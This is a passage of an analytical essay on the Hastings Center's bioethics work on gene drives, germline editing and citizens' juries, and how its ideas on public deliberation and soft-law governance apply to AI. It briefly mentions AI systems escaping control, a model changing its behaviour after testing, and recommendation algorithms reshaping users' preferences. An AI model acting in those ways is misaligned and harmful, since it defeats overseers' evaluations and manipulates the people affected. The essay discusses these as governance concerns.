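He did acknowledge that the cases most in need of deliberation, such as gene drives in malaria mosquitoes, may also be the ones where waiting does the most harm. But a national deliberation can run alongside the research, without delaying it, while the mosquitoes are still in laboratory cages. Lives would be lost to delay only if organizers waited to begin until the mosquitoes were ready for release.

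### The human gene editing debate

Much of the same argument applies to editing human embryos, eggs or sperm, which changes the genes that descendants inherit. Kaebnick made this comparison because many people regard the human genome as a shared heritage. In December 2015 an international summit called for "broad societal consensus" on such editing. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018, critics accused him of violating a consensus. According to *Human Genome Editing*, in Issues in Science and Technology, some meant a political consensus, others a scientific one, and a few the societal consensus that the summit had called for.

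Eric Juengst, a philosopher at the University of North Carolina, argued in *Crowdsourcing the Moral Limits of Human Gene Editing* (2017) that the National Academies' 2017 report on human gene editing neither opened the door to inheritable changes nor maintained the limit against enhancement, the use of editing to improve traits beyond what health requires. Many readers thought it had done both. Juengst based his reading on the committee's strong commitment to bringing diverse public voices into policy. If the public is to help set the limits, a committee of experts cannot already have fixed them.

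In *Toward Public Bioethics?* (2017), an editorial in the *Hastings Center Report*, Kaebnick presented this essay as an argument that the committee had not managed to rethink the rules. He paired it with a column by Sarah Chan of the University of Edinburgh, who wanted a sustained effort to rethink the rules for embryo research.

Mildred Solomon, then the Center's president, questioned what commitments to public engagement amount to. In a 2018 talk, she asked whether "the public" means people living nearby, stakeholders, or distant citizens who worry about losing a species. She also asked whose authority should prevail when the public is unduly afraid of the science, according to *Hastings President Calls Attention to Public Engagement in Setting Science Policy*. In 2019, she said that calls for engagement had become almost ritualistic because nobody backed them with resources and political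 will.

The Hastings Center's *In Search of Authentic Public Engagement* (2019) reports that Maschke, a research scholar at the Center, said at the same 2019 event that people sometimes promote engagement more to educate the public and "get them on board" than to hear what it thinks. The strongest form of engagement would require researchers to get the public's authorization before they began, and she noted that few people who call for engagement mean this. Kaebnick's soft requirement does not include such authorization either.

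The Hastings Center has published conflicting advice on human gene editing. Its *Gene Editing* lists one essay that supports a global moratorium on heritable editing and another titled *Pursue Public Engagement, but Don't Expect 'Broad Societal Consensus'*. Several of the listed essays are by Chinese bioethicists responding to He Jiankui's experiment.

### Deliberation in practice

The 2021 special report discussed at length how to run a deliberation. Its editors identified three difficulties: choosing participants, dealing with unequal power among them, and capturing moral views that are hard to put into words. Two essays recommended storytelling for sharing such views. Another proposed working with more narrowly defined groups of stakeholders, which would be easier to organize but could not claim to represent everyone.

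Most research on public views of human germline editing has avoided these difficulties by not asking people to deliberate. *A decade of public engagement regarding human germline gene editing* (Geuverink, Houtman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 31 studies. Nineteen used surveys, while only one organized dialogues and one combined polls with online group deliberation. In 27 of the 31, researchers reported biases in their samples, such as too many highly educated participants.

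A citizens' jury in Australia came much closer to Fishkin's model, although it considered only human uses. According to *Genome Editing* (2022), the project's final report, 23 people met at Old Parliament House in Canberra from 17 to 21 June 2021 to discuss under what conditions human genome editing might be acceptable. The organizers had first mapped the range of Australians' views, and they chose jurors to reflect both that range and the country's demographics. Seven experts gave presentations and answered questions. The jurors then drafted recommendations in small groups and combined them. For comparison, the researchers also recruited a control group of 21 people and surveyed 1,008 other Australians.

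Most jurors were cautiously optimistic. They wanted editing used only to relieve suffering, improve quality of life and reduce deaths in childhood, with proper regulation and fair access. They thought heritable editing should wait for more research and community engagement. A minority had reservations about any editing, especially of embryos, while others feared that too much regulation would hold the technology back. The majority's view was close to that of earlier expert reports. This may be because the experts had judged the public's values well, or because the presentations moved the jurors toward the experts' views.

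The jury did best on the quality of its deliberation. Its size limited how well it could represent the country. If Australians were evenly split on a question, even a random group of 23 could easily contain from 7 to 16 supporters. The organizers wrote that such results "should not be seen as decisive".

The jury's effect on policy is harder to find. Two jurors presented the findings to a group of policy makers in medical science, according to the Australian Department of Health's *Is human gene editing good for our health?*, and the researchers later reported five policy themes to officials in Australia and abroad. Australia legalized mitochondrial donation, which most jurors had cautiously supported, but they had not discussed it in detail, and nothing indicates that their opinion changed the outcome. The project's grant of A$460,000 comes to A$20,000 per juror, though it also paid for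 the interviews and surveys. A government could afford such a jury occasionally but hardly for every release, which supports Kaebnick's preference for general guidance.

In September 2022, a British citizens' jury considered whether the government should ever change the law to allow the editing of human embryos for serious genetic conditions. Involve, which led the jury's facilitation, describes its members as 22 patients, relatives and carers affected by genetic disorders, so they were not a cross-section of the public. According to the blog post *What's the use of the UK Citizens jury on human embryo editing?* (2024), a majority supported changing the law in some cases under very strict rules, and no regulator or parliamentary body had commissioned the jury.

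In *Science*, Dryzek, Nicol and colleagues (2020), including several of the Australian organizers, proposed a global citizens' assembly that would meet for a week or more, perhaps to decide whether there should be global principles for regulating genome editing. It would follow a series of national events and have at least 100 members, none of them scientists, policy makers or activists in the field. A version of the plan listed by FRIS, a Flemish research database, sets the minimum at 24. The assembly does not appear to have met. *Lessons from the Democratic Odyssey* (2026) names several of the few citizens' assemblies held across borders, including ones on climate and on pollinators, but none on genome editing.

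The deliberation with the clearest influence on policy concerned synthetic biology and wild nature. The members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) include governments and private conservation groups. IUCN drew 16 of these members by lot, balanced by region and type of organization, and replaced ten that declined (IUCN 2024). The members then chose their own delegates, one of whom came from the US State Department. Fifteen delegates attended the final meeting in Bangkok in January 2024, after a week of training in Nairobi. In anonymous votes, they were unanimous on all but two points.

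The delegates' 80 recommendations became a starting point for the policy that IUCN adopted at its October 2025 congress (IUCN 2025). The policy neither supports nor opposes synthetic biology and calls for case-by-case decisions. The congress also voted down a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species, by a single vote according to GMWatch, which opposes the technology. The result is close to what Kaebnick had recommended, but it did not come from the public. Although IUCN called the group a citizens' assembly, it drew the delegates from the same organizations that would later vote on the policy. The Australian jurors were ordinary citizens, but no agency had to act on what they decided.

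## What has the Center carried over to AI, and how well does it fit?

The Center's main project on AI grew out of a January 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, invited leading AI researchers there to discuss safety, and Elon Musk committed $10 million for research at the meeting. Wendell Wallach, the Center's adviser and a technology ethicist at Yale, noticed that few of the guests studied machine ethics, engineering ethics or the causes of major accidents. He and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bart Selman proposed workshops to bring these fields together, as Wallach, Gomes and colleagues recount in *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*, the project's draft final report.

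The Future of Life Institute's *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of Autonomous Machines* lists a recommended grant of $180,000. The Hastings Center's project page lists Wallach as principal investigator and Kaebnick as the Center's own investigator. Kaebnick helped edit the final report, but Wallach and Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, wrote its chapters on governance.

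### Three workshops and three recommendations

The Center used its usual format, bringing together 20 to 25 people from different fields. They met three times between the fall of 2015 and the spring of 2018, for two days each time. They discussed how to build machines that take account of human values, and whether safety work on present systems would help control future ones that surpass human abilities. They mostly set aside unemployment and autonomous weapons, which other groups were already studying.

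The meetings produced three recommendations, which The Hastings Center announced in *Policy Recommendations*. The first was that governments, companies, international bodies and AI laboratories should convene an International Congress for the Governance of AI by November 2019. The second was that universities should train scholars who understand both AI and ethics, and that funders should support research centers that combine the two fields. The third was that funders should also pay for detailed studies of AI in individual sectors of the economy, beginning with health care.

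Wallach and colleagues wrote that the workshops had played a "seminal role" in creating a worldwide network of people working on AI safety and ethics, but that the workshops' part in the field's growing understanding was "impossible to measure". Their evidence is mostly the later careers and recollections of participants. John Havens, who ran an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, said that he had learned a great deal at the first workshop and met people who helped his work. A discussion of children and AI at the third workshop contributed to a joint initiative of UNICEF and the World Economic Forum. These are real effects, but Musk's donation paid for 36 other projects, and several participants were prominent before they attended. The statement that the workshops' part is impossible to measure is therefore easier to defend than the claim of a seminal role.

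Algorithmic bias, in which a system trained on skewed data treats some people unfairly, got little or no attention in Puerto Rico or at the first workshop, but within two years it was a central concern. Francesca Rossi of IBM, who attended all three workshops, said at a public panel that people outside the AI community had raised the issue, according to Carnegie Council's *Control and Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Kaebnick had warned that experts on gene drives might overlook some outcomes, and the workshop group, which Wallach had chosen for its variety, overlooked one that was already affecting people.

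### One committee for each technology

The clearest link between biotechnology and AI is the governance coordinating committee, an idea that Marchant and Wallach had begun to develop in 2013. They set it out in *Coordinating Technology Governance*, a 2015 article in Issues in Science and Technology that opens with Chinese researchers using CRISPR on human embryos. They argued that new technologies develop faster than legislatures and agencies can respond, which they called the pacing problem, and that so many agencies, companies and advocacy groups issue rules and advice that nobody can keep track of it all. They proposed a committee for each technology that would monitor the field, find gaps in its oversight and coordinate those who govern it.

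Marchant and Wallach suggested AI and robotics or synthetic biology for a pilot. They later explained (2018) that both fields were fairly new and had few rules, and that opinion about them had not yet hardened. They thought it might be too late for genetically modified food.

Wallach connected this idea to the debate over cost-benefit analysis in a May 2016 talk, *CBA in the Governance of Synthetic Biology*. He called that analysis necessary but not sufficient for making policy. Using gene drives as an example, he asked how a committee might work, including whether it should start with a cost-benefit analysis of one particular drive and what the public should do. On one slide he suggested, in the form of a question, a "Danish model", probably meaning Denmark's consensus conferences, in which lay citizens question experts and write a report.

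A committee would have no power to make rules. Marchant and Wallach compared it to an orchestra conductor, who coordinates the players without playing an instrument. Its staff would collect the existing programs and proposals for governing a technology, look for gaps and contradictions, and warn of new problems. They could rate how well programs met their stated goals and give reporters and the public reliable information. When nobody was dealing with a problem, they would bring the interested parties together to negotiate. With drones, for example, the staff might point out that aviation regulators were not addressing privacy, then consult companies, legislators and advocacy groups about who should.

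For AI, the committee would first ask whether better engineering could solve a problem. Next it would try soft law, meaning standards, codes and professional norms that governments do not directly enforce. Legislation would come last. Marchant called soft law a second-best solution whose main advantage is speed. He conceded that responsible companies tend to comply while others don't, and that vague principles can make a problem look solved when it isn't.

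He and Wallach therefore proposed indirect ways to enforce it. An insurer could refuse to cover a company that ignored a safety standard, and a journal could refuse to publish the company's papers. A court could treat the standard as evidence of what reasonable care requires. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States, could act against a company that publicly adopted a code and then broke it.

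Some of these ideas came from biology. Marchant traced the soft-law approach to technology to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on voluntary guidelines for genetic engineering. He also suggested that universities could expand the committees that review hazardous biological research, or create similar ones, to check compliance with AI codes.

By July 2021 Marchant was discussing a review of 634 soft-law programs for AI (Carnegie Council, 2021), so there was plenty to coordinate. The count supports his complaint about clutter, but it does not show how many companies followed any of the programs.

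The model does not provide broad public deliberation. A committee would bring together companies, agencies, scholars and advocacy groups, who would not represent the public as Kaebnick's definition requires. Marchant and Wallach admitted in Issues in Science and Technology that soft law also lacks the procedures for public participation that ordinary regulation offers. An American agency must usually publish a proposed rule and take comments, while an industry group can write a code in private. A shift from regulation to soft law could therefore give citizens less say. A committee could commission a citizens' jury to make up for this, but its assigned duties do not require one.

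### What became of the congress

Wallach had suggested holding the international congress in 2020 or 2021, but the participants in the third workshop all wanted it within a year if possible. One of them called too much care "the enemy of the good", a view at odds with that of the Center's own scholars, who were defending precaution. About 70 leaders from companies and international organizations endorsed the plan in New York in September 2018.

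The congress did not meet by November 2019. Its organizers planned to hold it in Prague in April 2020 and expected up to 450 participants, according to the City of Prague's *Prague co-organises ICGAI Congress*. The pandemic forced them to cancel six weeks beforehand. According to the World Technology Network, one of the conveners, they tried to hold it in May 2021 but held two online sessions that spring instead. The Hastings Center was one of the supporting partners. The main product was a proposal for a Global Governance Network for AI, according to ICGAI, the congress's website, which dates the initiative from 2018 to 2021.

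Wallach told the first online session that the organizers had never imagined having legislative authority. He also criticized "patronizing inclusivity", in which powerful people decide who speaks for everyone else, according to Carnegie Council's *Catalyzing Cooperation* (2021). As one remedy, he mentioned letting groups affected by AI elect their own representatives to international bodies. That would give them spokespeople they trust, but the representatives would still speak for interest groups, and a cross-section of citizens would not be deliberating.

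The committees were no more successful than the congress. The project's final report acknowledged that no country had set one up, but added that this mattered less than the discussion the idea had stimulated. In *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, written after expert workshops in 2023, Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen still described international AI governance as fragmented and proposed a Global AI Observatory to do much of what the committees were meant to do. By then they also said that a treaty would be preferable, and that soft law was needed because the world could not wait for one.

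The United Nations has come closest to the original plan. In 2020 its secretary-general proposed an advisory body on AI, which Wallach thought was very similar to what his group had in mind. That body's 2024 report recommended an international scientific panel and a regular global dialogue on AI governance, as AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* recounts. The General Assembly established both in August 2025. The congress's organizers had supported the secretary-general's proposal and contributed to consultations on it, but Wallach described ideas passing back and forth among many groups, so it is unclear how much of the result came from the organizers.

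### Kaebnick on who should do the moral thinking

Kaebnick's essays on AI focus more on what people should keep doing for themselves than on institutions. In *What Does AI Jesus Teach Us?*, a December 2024 Hastings Center essay, he discusses an art installation in a Swiss Catholic church, where visitors entered a confessional and asked questions of an animated Jesus that ran on ChatGPT. He accepts the usual objections that such systems make mistakes, repeat the biases in their training material, or cause people to lose skills. But he finds these objections inadequate, because better models might correct the mistakes and many people would still recoil. A friend who was writing a biography told Kaebnick that he would rather die than let an AI write it.

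Kaebnick gave a better reason as a journal editor. In 2023 the editors of seven journals issued guidance that barred listing AI systems as authors but let human authors use them to generate text, according to The Hastings Center's *Journal Editors Issue Guidance on the Use of AI in Scholarly Publishing*. In *Editors' Statement on the Responsible Use of Generative AI Technologies*, Kaebnick, Magnus and colleagues (2023) granted that AI might eventually write as well as people do. They still reserved authorship for full members of the moral community, and acknowledged that this could look like settling the question by definition. They argued that the journals exist partly to build a community of people who think about bioethics, which a journal full of excellent machine-written articles would not do.

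The essay extends this argument to society. In a democracy, public policy is legitimate only if citizens collectively authorize it. Kaebnick argues that moral rules likewise need the endorsement of the people who live under them, and that this endorsement means little unless they have thought the rules through together. He objects to visitors letting the artificial Jesus do their moral thinking for them, but not to their using it to search theological texts and think more clearly.

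This argument is stronger than the one about errors, because it would hold even for a flawless machine, but it is harder to apply. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice and then agrees with the answer has endorsed it in some sense, and if millions of people consult the same few systems, their agreement may come more from the systems than from one another. Kaebnick gives no test for telling help from replacement. He also suggests that AI could take over mostly technical jobs such as diagnosis, but Adam Finkel's inventory of value judgments inside cost-benefit analysis shows how much moral choice a technical procedure can hide. Somebody must decide, for example, how many false alarms a diagnostic system should accept to avoid one missed cancer.

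In 2026 Kaebnick addressed the claim that AI is coming whatever anyone does. Pope Leo XIV had issued an encyclical on AI, *Magnifica humanitas*, that called for regulation and warned against treating AI as a god. A founder of AGI House, a shared home for software developers in Silicon Valley, replied that AI would achieve what religions promise of their deities. In The Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?*, Kaebnick responds with Plato's puzzle about whether things are good because God chooses them or God chooses them because they are good. A believer can reply that God and goodness are inseparable. Nobody can say the same of AI, because it is easy to imagine an AI choosing something terrible. People therefore have to judge AI's effects by standards that do not come from AI, however powerful it becomes.

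Kaebnick distinguishes the claim that nobody can stop AI from the claim that the result will be wonderful. Enthusiasts tend to conflate the two, but the first doesn't support the second. If AI really were beyond control, he remarks, the sensible response might be to run for the hills. His argument shows that people should still want regulation, but not that regulation would work.

Others at the Center had accepted part of the inevitability claim. David Roscoe, who chaired its advisory council, introduced the AI project's findings in 2018 by saying that innovation is impossible to stop and that the project was looking for guardrails, not stop signs. Russell told the same audience that human-level AI might be worth about fifteen thousand trillion dollars and doubted that anyone in the room could put a stop sign in front of that much money. Guardrails are compatible with Kaebnick's essay, but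 they are weaker than the precaution he had defended for gene drives. That approach depended on off ramps, which are useless if everyone has already ruled out taking them.

Both essays appeared in the Center's Bioethics Forum, whose contributors speak for themselves, not the Center. Much of the Center's other recent writing on AI is about medicine and care, in keeping with the project's third recommendation.

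### Do the conditions for deliberation hold?

Kaebnick thought broad public deliberation was most useful when the questions are new and morally unclear, regulators overlook intangible concerns, politicians have little reason to correct the regulators, and disinformation distorts opinion. His two essays do not apply these conditions to AI, so applying them to the AI of late 2026 goes beyond what he wrote.

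Advanced AI meets the first condition at least as well as gene drives do. No society has had to decide whether a machine may act as a spiritual guide, or how far an AI system may help design its successor. Many narrower questions are more familiar. For example, if a lender's software rejects applicants because of their race, existing discrimination law is a reasonable place to start.

The second condition also seems to hold. Marchant and Wallach noted that several concerns about AI, including its effects on human relationships, fall within no agency's jurisdiction. An agency that does act will use the powers it has. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The FTC was using its authority over unfair and deceptive practices, which Marchant and Wallach had wanted it to use against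 companies that broke their own codes. That authority lets the FTC investigate whether a company misled its customers, but it doesn't extend to whether people should let machines do their moral thinking.

The third condition fits much less well. Politicians could ignore gene drives because few voters had heard of them, but governments now give AI a lot of attention. In early 2026, 88 countries and international organizations adopted a declaration on AI in New Delhi. On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to his office. By Kaebnick's reasoning, this attention weakens the case for a special public process. It doesn't eliminate the case, because leaders can talk constantly about safety and economic competition while neglecting the questions in his essays.

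Disinformation is the hardest condition to judge. Companies have money at stake and critics compete for attention, but exaggerated hopes and fears are not necessarily deliberate falsehoods. The case that AI meets Kaebnick's four conditions is strong for one, fairly strong for another and doubtful for the other two. That is enough to support deliberation on a few basic questions, but hardly on every new product.

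One way to choose those questions is to ask whether people can avoid the technology, as they can avoid labeled food but not altered mosquitoes. Deliberation makes most sense for the uses of AI that people cannot avoid. A churchgoer can walk past the artificial Jesus, but a job applicant may be unable to avoid an employer's screening software, and nobody can opt out of the effects of a system that escapes control.

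### Staged trials and waiting periods

The closest recent parallel to staged trials of gene drives is a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The legislation would also let governments block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, much as Kaebnick opposed a moratorium on releasing gene-edited organisms. Nothing indicates that Amodei drew on the Center's work, and drug regulators were using staged trials long before either man wrote.

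Both plans put the check before a step that may be hard to undo, but they allow very different amounts of time. The National Academies committee gave the example of a limit on interbreeding over ten generations. For a mosquito that breeds every two to three weeks, checking that limit would take about five to seven months, and it was only one test in one phase. A wait of 60 to 90 days is useful only if evaluators can find the danger in that time. They may be able to detect that a model gives dangerous instructions, but they are less likely to learn whether people who confide in it for years stop confiding in one another.

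Private control of AI makes the comparison harder. Someone who wants to release a gene drive needs land, permits and usually the cooperation of the people nearby, which gives the public several chances to notice. An AI company can train a model inside its own data centers before outsiders know it exists. Kaebnick's soft requirement relied on developers doing their research in the open, and competing companies have strong reasons to keep theirs secret. Amodei's evaluators would see more than the public does, but they would be experts, so they would improve the testing without giving citizens a say.

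A company can also withdraw or change a model that runs on its own computers. Nobody can do this with released mosquitoes that carry a gene drive, so AI is easier to govern in this respect. The advantage disappears once a company lets people download the model, because it no longer controls the copies. Frequent updates cause another problem. Wallach and colleagues warned that a system that keeps learning can change its behavior after testing, and that few companies could afford to retest it constantly. Approval of one version may therefore reveal little about the version people use a year later.

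At the 2018 panel, Russell cited social media as a precedent. Companies built simple learning algorithms to show people articles they were likely to click on, and he said the algorithms changed people's behavior and preferences in ways nobody had intended. No single update would have looked like the release of a new organism. A citizens' assembly that met once, before the first version, would have had little to discuss, and one that waited for clear evidence of harm would have met after the habits had formed. For AI, citizens would need to meet regularly to revise the general guidance Kaebnick wanted from them as the systems and their uses change.
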